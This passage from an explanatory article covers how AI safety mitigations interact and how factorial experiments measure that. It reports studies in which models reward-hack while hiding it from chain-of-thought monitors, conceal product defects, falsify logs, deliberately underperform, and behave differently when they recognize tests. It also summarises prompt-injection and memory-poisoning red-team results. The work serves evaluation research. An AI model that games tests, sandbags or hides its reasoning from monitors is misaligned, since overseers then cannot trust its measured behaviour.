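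The researchers switched two mitigations on and off. One was a stack of ten guardrails, including checks on who sent a message and a rule that two agents must approve major actions. The other was a safety advisor, an agent that reviews the others' decisions. With the plant starting in normal operation, the breach rates over about 72 sessions per cell were:

| Mitigations | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
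|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Advisor only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

When the advisor was present, adding the guardrails lowered GPT's breach rate by 16.7 points and raised Claude's by 9.8. Taken at face value, Claude's results show the worst kind of reversal, in which each mitigation helps alone but the two together do worse than no mitigation.

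The numbers are too uncertain to support that conclusion. GPT's fall has a standard error of about 5 points and is unlikely to be chance, but Claude's rise has a standard error of about 8 points and easily could be. The four-cell formula gives an interaction between guardrails and advisor of −11 points for GPT (standard error about 9) and +15 points for Claude (standard error about 11), neither of which is clearly different from zero.

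The difference between the two models is more convincing. The guardrails' effect differed by about 26 points, almost three standard errors. But the researchers also ran the plant without the advisor and with a coolant leak, and this was the largest difference among the four settings. Averaged over all four, the guardrails lowered GPT's breach rate by 6.9 points and raised Claude's by 2.1, a 9-point difference that is less than two standard errors. The standard errors may also be too small, because their calculation assumes that every session was independent, but pairs of sessions used the same attack strategy. Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed and recommend using more seeds to retest the largest effects.

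The attacks also differed between the models, because the attacker generated new messages for each one. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against both models, Claude's breach rate was lower than GPT's (8.7% against 11.4%), whereas in the original experiment Claude's overall rate had been higher (37.5% against 23.7%). None of the replayed sessions came from the setting with both mitigations and normal operation, so the researchers never tested the most striking result with identical attacks.

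#### Could the guardrails have made Claude less safe?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails work only when agents express their decisions in a recognizable form, such as a request for an action or a citation of a procedure. They say the Claude agents more often put harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails missed. This could explain why the guardrails didn't help, but missing an attack doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

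Their account of the advisor fits a rise in breaches better. The advisor ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and when attackers posed as someone in authority, the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor opposed. An approval could give the other agents a reason to comply. But for Claude, the advisor alone was associated with a lower breach rate, so this account explains a rise only if the guardrails made bad approvals more harmful, which the experiment doesn't establish.

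### Layers that catch different attacks

Some combinations work much better than their parts. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts from more than 15,000 players, whom they randomly assigned to different models and versions of the task.

Players faced three defenses in random order: a check for forbidden words, a second AI call that judged whether the player was attacking, and a detailed system prompt. Those who beat all three moved on to a final level that combined them. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who attempted the final level won, depending on the version of the task. The players adapted their attacks, so this is useful evidence that layers can be hard to beat together even when each is beatable alone. Some players probably gave up before they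 ran out of ideas, which would make the combination look stronger than it was.

To see whether the defenses caught different attacks, Pfister and colleagues submitted the last prompt from each session to all three defenses. Only 14.5% of these prompts were stopped by all three, and each defense caught some that the other two missed. This choice of prompts exaggerates the difference because a session ends when the player wins or gives up, so many of the last prompts had already beaten at least one defense. The overlap might be larger among ordinary attacks.

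These defenses could complement each other without any of them becoming more effective, as cancer drugs do when they help different patients. To measure an interaction, the study would also have needed to compare the combined system's response to each prompt with the response predicted from each defense's separate results.

Luo and Han found a similar benefit with guard models. One output guard reduced breaches by 67.0% and another by 70.8%, averaged over five attacks and two models. Together they reduced breaches by 83.7%. If the guards worked independently (Bliss independence), the expected reduction would be roughly 90%, so they probably caught many of the same attacks. Every combination of guards that Luo and Han report reduced breaches more than its best single guard, as you would expect from layers that only block.

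Layers that modify the prompt were less predictable. Two of them, which Luo and Han label SR and ICD, reduced breaches by 18.1% and 12.1% when used alone, so Bliss predicts a combined reduction of about 28%. Applying SR first gave 21.9%, which is below that prediction, and applying ICD first gave 30.5%, which is slightly above it. Luo and Han don't report repeated runs of each order, so some of the difference could be chance, but an evaluator who tested only one order couldn't have noticed it.

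#### Costs that the refusal rate misses

A combination of layers can make a system worse for ordinary users without causing any refusals. Pfister and colleagues found that even when the chatbot did answer, defensive system prompts made its answers shorter and changed their content. An evaluator who counts only refusals would miss this. Luo and Han also measured answer quality, and two of their recommended stacks slightly lowered it on both newer models.

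### Faults in putting layers together

A layer may also stop working because of a bug in the software that connects it to the others. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports such a failure in a test of four defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious information in an AI agent's long-term memory. One of the defenses, a reranker, checks stored memories when the agent retrieves them and discards any that seem untrustworthy.

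The reranker worked when tested alone, but in the stack, where each defense was wrapped around the next, it could no longer reach the memory store and raised an error on every question. Bhowmik noticed and fixed the problem before the reported runs, but only because the program crashed. If the software had skipped the reranker after each error, the test would have produced normal-looking results for a stack with one layer missing.

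An earlier version of the code had a silent fault of this kind. If a call to one of the AI-based defenses kept failing, the program treated the content as safe. In the corrected version, a failed call stops the run, and an automated check confirms that each defense returned exactly one verdict for every item it was supposed to judge. This is a simple precaution for any stack, because you can't tell from the breach rate alone whether a layer approved an attack or never ran.

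Such a fault is an interaction under the four-cell definition, because the layer works alone but fails when combined with another. A developer can fix it by repairing the broken connection, without changing either defense. The excess refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack need a different remedy, because a cautious prompt and a layer that garbles requests may conflict even when both work as designed.

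#### What stacking cost on harmless conversations

Once the stack worked, Bhowmik measured its overhead on ordinary conversations without attacks. A detector for suspicious messages increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 1.5%, and the reranker increased it by 3.0%. The full stack increased it by 4.5%, the sum of the two. The other two defenses made no model calls and never blocked anything.

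None of the defenses measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. However, the reranker, when used alone, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the discarded memories and found a good reason to discard only two.

In the stack, the reranker withheld memories from just 8.0% of questions. The detector had blocked a few messages earlier, which changed the memories the agent stored, so the reranker was judging different material in the two tests. Bhowmik therefore rejects the interpretation that the other layers made the reranker less overcautious. The experiment also cannot show how the defenses would interact during an attack, because they so rarely blocked anything.

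### Do more layers mean more interference?

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that every added component gives layers more ways to interfere with one another, and that the complexity makes mistakes in a safety argument more likely. The number of possible interactions grows quickly. Seven layers form 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more.

Most of those possibilities may not matter. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, ten of the 21 pairs consist of two layers that only block, and these cannot weaken each other on a fixed set of prompts if the software works properly. The other eleven pairs include the priming prompt or the perturbation layer, which are the likely cause of the unexpected refusals. The number of layers that change the text or the model's behavior is therefore a better guide to the risk of interference than the total number of layers.

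The argument about complexity applies more widely. Bhowmik's fault came from how the defenses were connected, so a layer that only blocks could fail in the same way. Each blocking layer can also add false refusals, even if it never interferes with another layer. But the players in *Gandalf the Red* found three combined defenses far harder to beat than any one of them, so a developer who never stacked defenses could give up considerable protection.

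## Can a mitigation make monitoring or grading less reliable?

A mitigation can change the signal that a monitor or evaluator relies on, so that the measured rate of misbehavior falls further than the actual rate. This kind of antagonism is easy to miss because it distorts the score that should reveal it. Researchers have studied two cases in some detail: training that discourages suspicious reasoning, and training against covert behavior in models that can tell when they are being tested.

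### Training pressure on visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can have a second model read it and flag signs of cheating or deception. The developer may also be tempted to penalize the flagged reasoning in training. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained this way can keep misbehaving while its chain of thought shows less of the misbehavior.

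A four-cell test of this problem varies whether training rewards reasoning that the monitor accepts and whether the monitor screens the finished model's answers. It measures the share of answers that involve cheating and get through, so the evaluator needs a way to identify cheating without the monitor.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to detect cheating. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model two tests for each programming problem. Code that passed both but failed a third, hidden test counted as cheating. They trained the model three times with a reward for satisfying the monitor and three times without it. Before this training, they showed the model some examples of cheating, so the results don't indicate how often an ordinary model would start to cheat.

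With the extra reward, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, but then it went back to cheating and the monitor no longer detected it. On two other tasks, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language, the monitor became much less accurate even without pressure on the reasoning, and pressure reduced its accuracy further. Anwar and colleagues also found that cheating increased more slowly under pressure, so a developer would have to weigh that benefit against the damage to monitoring.

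An overlapping team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, then tried to repair a coding model that had learned to evade the monitor. Their training rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's own output, and never uses the monitor's verdicts. The results fill a four-cell table for repair and monitoring:

| Share of answers that cheat and get through | No monitor | Monitor blocks flagged answers |
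|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 16.7% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the share of cheating answers the monitor flagged, which was 1.4% before repair and 37.4% after. Blocking flagged answers would have removed about 1 percentage point of cheating from the damaged model and 10 points from the repaired one. Bliss independence predicts a cheating rate of 26.2% with repair and monitoring together. The calculated rate is lower, so the two are synergistic by that baseline.

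The table doesn't show how much damage the pressure did, because it has no row for a model trained without pressure. The researchers also chose a starting model that often cheated and hid it, so 1.4% is probably close to the worst case.

### Monitoring can fail without direct pressure

The row for a model trained without pressure is essential because ordinary training can also make a monitor less useful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the stated task, while the other was rewarded for something else, such as exceeding the word limit in the prompt. Neither reward depended on the reasoning.

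Across three tasks and three base models, the wrongly rewarded models cheated in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating answers, because the models' reasoning was still mostly about the stated task. That figure may not be typical, since some of these rewards directly contradicted the instructions, which is worse than most accidental flaws in a reward. Still, an evaluator who finds that a monitor is weak after training under pressure cannot assume that the pressure weakened it.

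Documents about monitoring can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which a customer-service model learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a reasoning monitor and said the model would be shut down if the monitor detected concealment, but gave no examples of hidden reasoning. The model then denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After repair training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

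The Frontier Model Forum advises against training that might encourage models to conceal their reasoning. These experiments suggest that keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward isn't enough.

### Training that leaves monitoring intact

Letting graders see a model's reasoning in a small share of training may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that this had happened by accident with several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety organization Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's general score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4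 Thinking.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, though it is weaker evidence against a rare but important one. If a model had mentioned power-seeking goals in one in a thousand affected training attempts and then learned to stop mentioning them, the general score would hardly have changed. The review gives about a 3% chance that training suppressed this kind of warning sign.

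Current models also have little deliberate control over their reasoning. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning as instructed only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but training can change how a model reasons even if the model can't deliberately do so itself.

Some training that affects a model's reasoning improves monitoring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports gains as a by-product of ordinary training on tasks with checkable answers, though monitorability often plateaus or falls with longer training. The repair method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* also helped models that had not been deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe answers rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and unsafe answers fell from 25.7%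 to 19.0%. But most of the repair tests used deliberately damaged models, and the team says it is unknown whether the method would fix monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Behavioral tests act as a mitigation when a developer uses them to decide whether to release a model. They protect less if the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. This four-cell test measures how often a model acts covertly, with and without training against covert behavior, and when it does and doesn't think it is being tested. If training reduces covert behavior only when the model thinks it is being tested, the test results will overstate the protection.

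OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, studied such training in September 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when they inserted or removed statements about being tested in a model's reasoning. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect of recognizing a test therefore probably depends on the model and the test.

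Models can also learn to recognize tests without safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that during one stage of capability training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

They then compared the model from late in that stage with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training. They counted any reasoning about how a scenario might be graded or overseen, not just recognition that it was a test.

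| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent improvement in the log result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell these apart. Both rates rose in the other test, so the later training did not improve behavior everywhere. All these figures come from test scenarios. The rates of misaligned action before and after training are missing for situations that the model takes to be real.

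#### Why the missing cells are hard to fill

Keeping only the transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test is an unreliable way to exclude cases where it recognized one if training changes how often the model mentions what it has recognized. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. However, a model that identifies a test when asked afterwards may not have recognized it during the interaction.

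Reading the model's activations doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability tool, but none reliably predicted the symbol. They consider this an easy setting in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of six open models, but the correlation between the probe's score and the model's statements about being tested never exceeded 0.19.

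Training a model to reason more openly might help. At two of three settings, Anwar and colleagues' method made Qwen3-32B mention tests more often, in up to 28.1% of answers, up from 11.8%. The model also complied with far fewer harmful requests, so Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the training revealed that the model already recognized tests or changed its behavior more broadly.

A more practical approach is to change whether the model believes it is being evaluated. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%. An evaluator could test a model before and after safety training, with and without such a statement, to see whether the training helps more when the model has been told it is in a test. Some models might recognize the test without being told, which would make the difference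 look smaller than it is.

### Grader error that differs between cells

Any grader can distort a four-cell test if its error rates differ between cells, whether it is a monitor, a judge model or a person. Suppose the true breach rate in a cell is $p$. The grader catches a share $s$ of real breaches and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other answers. The measured breach rate is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

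If $s$ and $f$ are the same in all four cells, the measured interaction in percentage points is the true interaction multiplied by $s - f$, so grader error can shrink an interaction but cannot create one. If $s$ or $f$ varies between cells, grader error can shrink an interaction or create one.

In the first example of refusal training and rewriting, the true breach rates were 60% with neither mitigation, 30% with refusal training, 40% with rewriting and 35% with both. Suppose the grader makes no false alarms and catches 90% of breaches in the first three conditions, but only half when both mitigations are used. The measured rates would be 54%, 27%, 36% and 17.5%. Bliss independence predicts 18% for the pair, close to the measured 17.5%, so the mitigations would appear not to interact even though using both is worse than using refusal training alone.

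False alarms can be just as misleading. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a second version of the repair did not limit how far the model's behavior could change. It reduced cheating to 10.7%, but the monitor flagged 20.1% of the answers that involved no cheating.

| Coding model | Answers that cheat | Answers the monitor would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86% | about 2% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 27% | about 13% |
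| Repaired, without the limit | 11% | about 24% |

An evaluator who used the monitor's flags to measure cheating would rank these three models in reverse order. The figures for the repaired models are averages over three to five training runs that varied considerably, but the damaged model's rank is clear.

To find such errors, the evaluator should use a more trustworthy method to check a separate random sample of answers from each cell. Each sample has to include answers that the grader passed. In the invented example, checking 100 passed answers from each cell would reveal about 4 missed breaches with refusal training alone and about 21 with both mitigations. Checking only flagged answers would reveal no grader errors, because the grader makes no false alarms.

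Once the evaluator knows the error rates, the breach rate can be corrected:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

This works poorly when $s$ and $f$ are close, because small errors in estimating them cause large errors in the result. For the damaged coding model, an extreme case, the monitor flagged 1.4% of cheating answers and 2.9% of other answers, so its verdicts were almost useless for estimating how often the model cheated.

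### Checking what the model did

The better remedy is to measure outcomes with a method that doesn't depend on either mitigation. A hidden test, for example, shows whether code works regardless of what the reasoning looks like. Yan and Hewitt use direct checks, such as counting words to see whether an answer exceeds its limit, to measure the monitor's errors separately for each model in a pair. The power plant simulator in *NRT-Bench* is another direct check.

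Direct checks can be incomplete. Yan and Hewitt used ten tests per programming problem and acknowledge that code can pass all ten and still be wrong. Other tasks have no easy direct check. For the theorem-translation task, Anwar and colleagues had to use a judge model to decide whether translations were faithful. An evaluator would need to validate that judge in each cell.

A direct check only partly solves the problem of test recognition. An evaluator can use a log file to prove that a model falsified a value during a test, but not to establish what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real. Evidence from real use would help, but little is available. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They don't report how often the model took misaligned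 actions in that sample, so an evaluator can't compare that rate with the test results.

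## How does a factorial experiment detect an interaction?

A factorial experiment runs every combination of the chosen mitigations, so an evaluator can compare each one's effect with and without the others. If every mitigation is either on or off, $k$ mitigations make $2^k$ combinations, or cells, so three mitigations make eight.

Factorial experiments come from agriculture. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected the common advice that researchers should study one question at a time. In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) illustrated the problem with two researchers working on a new crop, one testing fertilizers on the variety that seems best and the other comparing varieties under a standard fertilizer. If the second researcher finds a better variety after three years, nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. An AI company has the same problem if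 one team tunes a filter around the current model while another trains the next model without the filter.

Yates also analyzed an experiment on peas. Nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash but by only 19.6 pounds with it. Anyone who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have thought it nearly worthless. The interaction was not statistically significant, though, so chance could explain the difference.

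### Three mitigations, eight cells

Suppose a developer has three mitigations: refusal training, an input filter, and a layer that rewrites each request in plainer words before it reaches the filter. The breach rates below are invented and, for now, treated as exact.

| Breach rate | Neither | Refusal training | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting | 40% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| With rewriting | 30% | 24% | 18% | 16% |

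A mitigation's main effect is the average change it makes across all settings of the others. Refusal training lowers the breach rate by 20 percentage points on the bare model, 2 with the filter, 6 with rewriting and 2 with both, so its main effect is a reduction of 7.5 points. The filter's main effect is a reduction of 15.5 points. Rewriting lowers the rate by 10 points on the bare model but raises it by 4, 8 and 8 points in the other three cases. Its main effect is an increase of 2.5 points, which describes none of the four cases well.

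For a two-way interaction, the evaluator applies the four-cell formula twice, once without the third mitigation and once with it, and averages the results.

| Pair | Third absent | Third present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filter | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Refusal training and rewriting | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Filter and rewriting | 18 | 4 | 11 |

The three-way interaction is the difference between the two middle columns, which is −14 points in every row. It equals the full stack's actual breach rate, 16%, minus the 30% expected from the smaller stacks if the pair interactions added up. The pairwise conflicts therefore do less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Yates's formulas divide the two-way interactions by 2 and the three-way interaction by 4, so an evaluator should check which convention a paper uses before comparing numbers.

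These figures are in percentage points and would differ on another scale. Under Bliss independence, the pairs still look antagonistic, with breach rates 1.6 to 2.4 times the prediction when the third mitigation is absent and 1.1 to 1.7 times when it is present. The harm from rewriting is a crossover, so it doesn't depend on scale.

The factorial design also needs fewer attempts than testing each mitigation separately. With 500 attempts per cell, the evaluator estimates the main effect of refusal training by comparing 2,000 attempts with it to 2,000 without it, and uses the same 4,000 attempts to estimate the main effects of the other two mitigations. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 12,000 attempts.

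### Adding one layer or removing one

Most researchers who want to know what each part of a system contributes use an ablation, which changes one part at a time. They either add each part to a bare system or remove it from the complete one.

If the developer adds each mitigation to the bare model separately, the breach rate falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 30% respectively. Multiplying these effects predicts a rate of 3.75% for the full stack, but the actual rate is 16%. The developer could not tell from these four measurements that rewriting raises the breach rate in every stack that contains another layer.

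Removing one layer at a time from the full stack reveals a problem with the rewriting layer, since the breach rate halves from 16% to 8% without it. But the developer can't tell whether rewriting is bad in itself, conflicts with the filter, or conflicts with refusal training. This method also makes refusal training look almost useless, because the breach rate rises only from 16% to 18% without it. But refusal training halves the breach rate on the bare model, so it could be a valuable backup if the other two layers failed.

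*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of AI agents that set up scientific software, raises the same issue for components that help only in combination. Adding either component alone would show no benefit, but removing either from the full system would eliminate the whole benefit, so each would seem responsible for all of it.

With three mitigations, the two kinds of ablation together happen to fill all eight cells. With seven, they fill only 16 of 128.

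An experiment can also resemble a factorial without being one. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, attacked simulated chatbot servers with no defenses, with a refusal filter, with usage limits, and with a full stack. The full stack also had two controls that neither partial stack had, so no cell combines only the refusal filter and usage limits. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a "fully crossed factorial design" for testing defenses against memory attacks, but it crosses nine models with six single defenses and a no-defense condition. That design can show whether a defense works better on one model than another, but not how two defenses interact.

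### The test for yes-or-no outcomes

Real breach rates come from a limited number of attempts, so the evaluator has to check whether chance could explain an apparent interaction. In the top row of the eight-cell table, the rates are 0.40 with neither mitigation, 0.20 with refusal training, 0.10 with the filter and 0.08 with both. Bliss predicts 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.05 for the pair. The interaction ratio compares the measured rate with this prediction:

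$$R = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} = \frac{0.08 \times 0.40}{0.20 \times 0.10} = 1.6$$

A ratio of 1 means no interaction under Bliss, and a ratio above 1 means antagonism. Statisticians test the logarithm of a ratio because its sampling error is closer to a normal distribution. With $n$ independent attempts in each cell, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\ln R) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{1-p}{p}}$$

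The four cells contribute 1.5, 4, 9 and 11.5 to the sum, for a total of 26. With 500 attempts per cell, the standard error is about 0.23. The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, which is about 2.1 standard errors from zero and just passes the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. With 100 attempts per cell, the standard error is about 0.51, so the logarithm is only 0.9 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio then runs from 0.6 to 4.3, which includes both useful synergy and severe antagonism.

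An evaluator has to test the interaction directly, not infer it from one effect being significant and another not. With 100 attempts per cell, refusal training clearly works without the filter (40% to 20%), while its effect with the filter (10% to 8%) is not significant. This doesn't establish that the filter interferes with refusal training, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be insignificant, as it is here under Bliss. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistaken inference among the likely reasons that so many underpowered interaction studies appear to succeed.

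### Why interactions need larger samples

Even 500 attempts per cell leave a substantial chance of missing the interaction in the example. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 920 attempts per cell. Detecting the three-way interaction in the eight-cell table would take about 2,400 attempts per cell, or more than 19,000 in total.

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why the numbers grow so quickly. Suppose an evaluator divides $N$ attempts equally among four cells, and individual outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$. A main effect is the difference between two averages, each based on half the attempts:

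$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the attempts:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the sample, so detecting an interaction takes four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the required sample quadruples again, to 16 times.

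A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. Even the interactions it detected would be misleading, because an estimate has to be unusually large to reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the size of the true interaction. A large interaction found in a small test will therefore probably be smaller in a larger one.

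The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. In Gelman's example, a treatment with an average effect of 0.6 varies from 0.45 in one group to 0.75 in another, so the interaction is half the main effect. If the effect varied from 0.3 to 0.9, the interaction would be as large as the main effect and the factor would be 4. If one mitigation completely cancels another, the interaction is twice the main effect, and the same sample is enough to detect either. Reversals, which matter most to a developer, are even larger relative to the main effect and therefore easier to detect. For medical trials with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a total sample of 664 for an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

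### Using the same requests in every cell

Evaluators can reduce the required sample by testing every cell on the same harmful requests, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. For each request $i$, the evaluator computes

$$d_i = y_{11,i} - y_{10,i} - y_{01,i} + y_{00,i}$$

where each $y$ is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, or the share of breaches if there are several attempts. The average of $d_i$ is the interaction in percentage points, and its standard error comes from how much $d_i$ varies between requests. If outcomes in the four cells have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$.

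Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on 164 programming problems, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

#### Repeated attempts are not independent

If an evaluator attacks 100 requests five times each, the 500 attempts per cell carry less information than 500 independent attempts would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as $1 + \rho(m-1)$ for $m$ attempts per request. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts on the same request. In the seven-layer experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, repeated runs against the undefended model had a correlation of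 0.62. With that correlation, the design effect is 3.5, so 500 attempts carry about as much information as 144 independent ones. The interaction ratio of 1.6 would then be only 1.1 standard errors from no interaction, before any gain from pairing.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage were up to three times too small when the analysis ignored the clustering of questions by passage. The usual remedy is to treat the request, not the attempt, as the unit of analysis. The evaluator can do this for the interaction ratio with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws requests at random, keeps all of each request's attempts in all four cells, and recalculates the ratio. The usual formulas for clustered standard errors become unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to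 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Repeated attempts still help, up to a point. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on new requests.

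Each repeat needs its own random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), or it may only reproduce the same result. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two runs on Llama-2 supported a conclusion about correlated failures, but a third run overturned it. If a mitigation changes the model's weights, the evaluator also has to repeat the training.

### Noise from the grader

Unstable grading adds further error. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical responses to the same grader with its randomness turned off, and 4.7% of pairs still received different verdicts on whether a breach had occurred. They therefore graded each distinct response five times and used the majority verdict wherever the same text appeared. Otherwise, two identical systems could appear to differ.

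Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the breach rate by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for the undefended model and most of the layers, but not at all for the guard model, because it left few harmful answers for the grader to refuse. An error that varies between cells can create a false interaction. They gave the unjudged responses to a second grader instead.

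The choice of grader adds uncertainty that repeated grading with the same grader can't reveal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined how results change with the judge model and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. An evaluator should therefore check whether the interaction still appears with a different grader.

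### Testing many interactions at once

A factorial experiment with three mitigations has seven effects to test, and one with seven mitigations has 21 pairwise interactions to test. If none of the pairs interacts and the tests are independent, running all 21 tests at the 5% level gives about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

Holm's method controls this risk. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 21 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0024. The interaction in the example has a p-value of about 0.04 with 500 independent attempts per cell, so it would pass only if the evaluator had chosen in advance to test that pair alone. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies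 the correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

### Breach rates near zero

Interactions become much harder to measure as breach rates fall. If all four rates in the example were a tenth as high (4%, 2%, 1% and 0.8%), the ratio would still be 1.6, but the evaluator would need more than eleven times as many attempts to detect it. If a cell has no breaches, the ratio is zero or undefined. The cell's true breach rate could still be above zero, since 300 independent attempts without a breach are compatible with a rate of about 1%.

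A very strong layer can therefore hide the effects of the other layers. In Maiorano's test, the refusal filter and the usage limits each reduced the number of successful jailbreak findings from 12 to 0, so the test could not show whether they helped or hindered each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed addressed this problem by also testing their stack without the guard model. Researchers can also use a stronger attack. Both approaches produce enough breaches to compare, but the interaction measured this way may differ from the one in the deployed stack under ordinary attacks.

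Statistical models can help by sharing information between cells. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with little data. But when a cell has almost no breaches, the estimate depends largely on the model's assumptions, so the evaluator should check how much it changes under different assumptions.

### Keeping everything else the same

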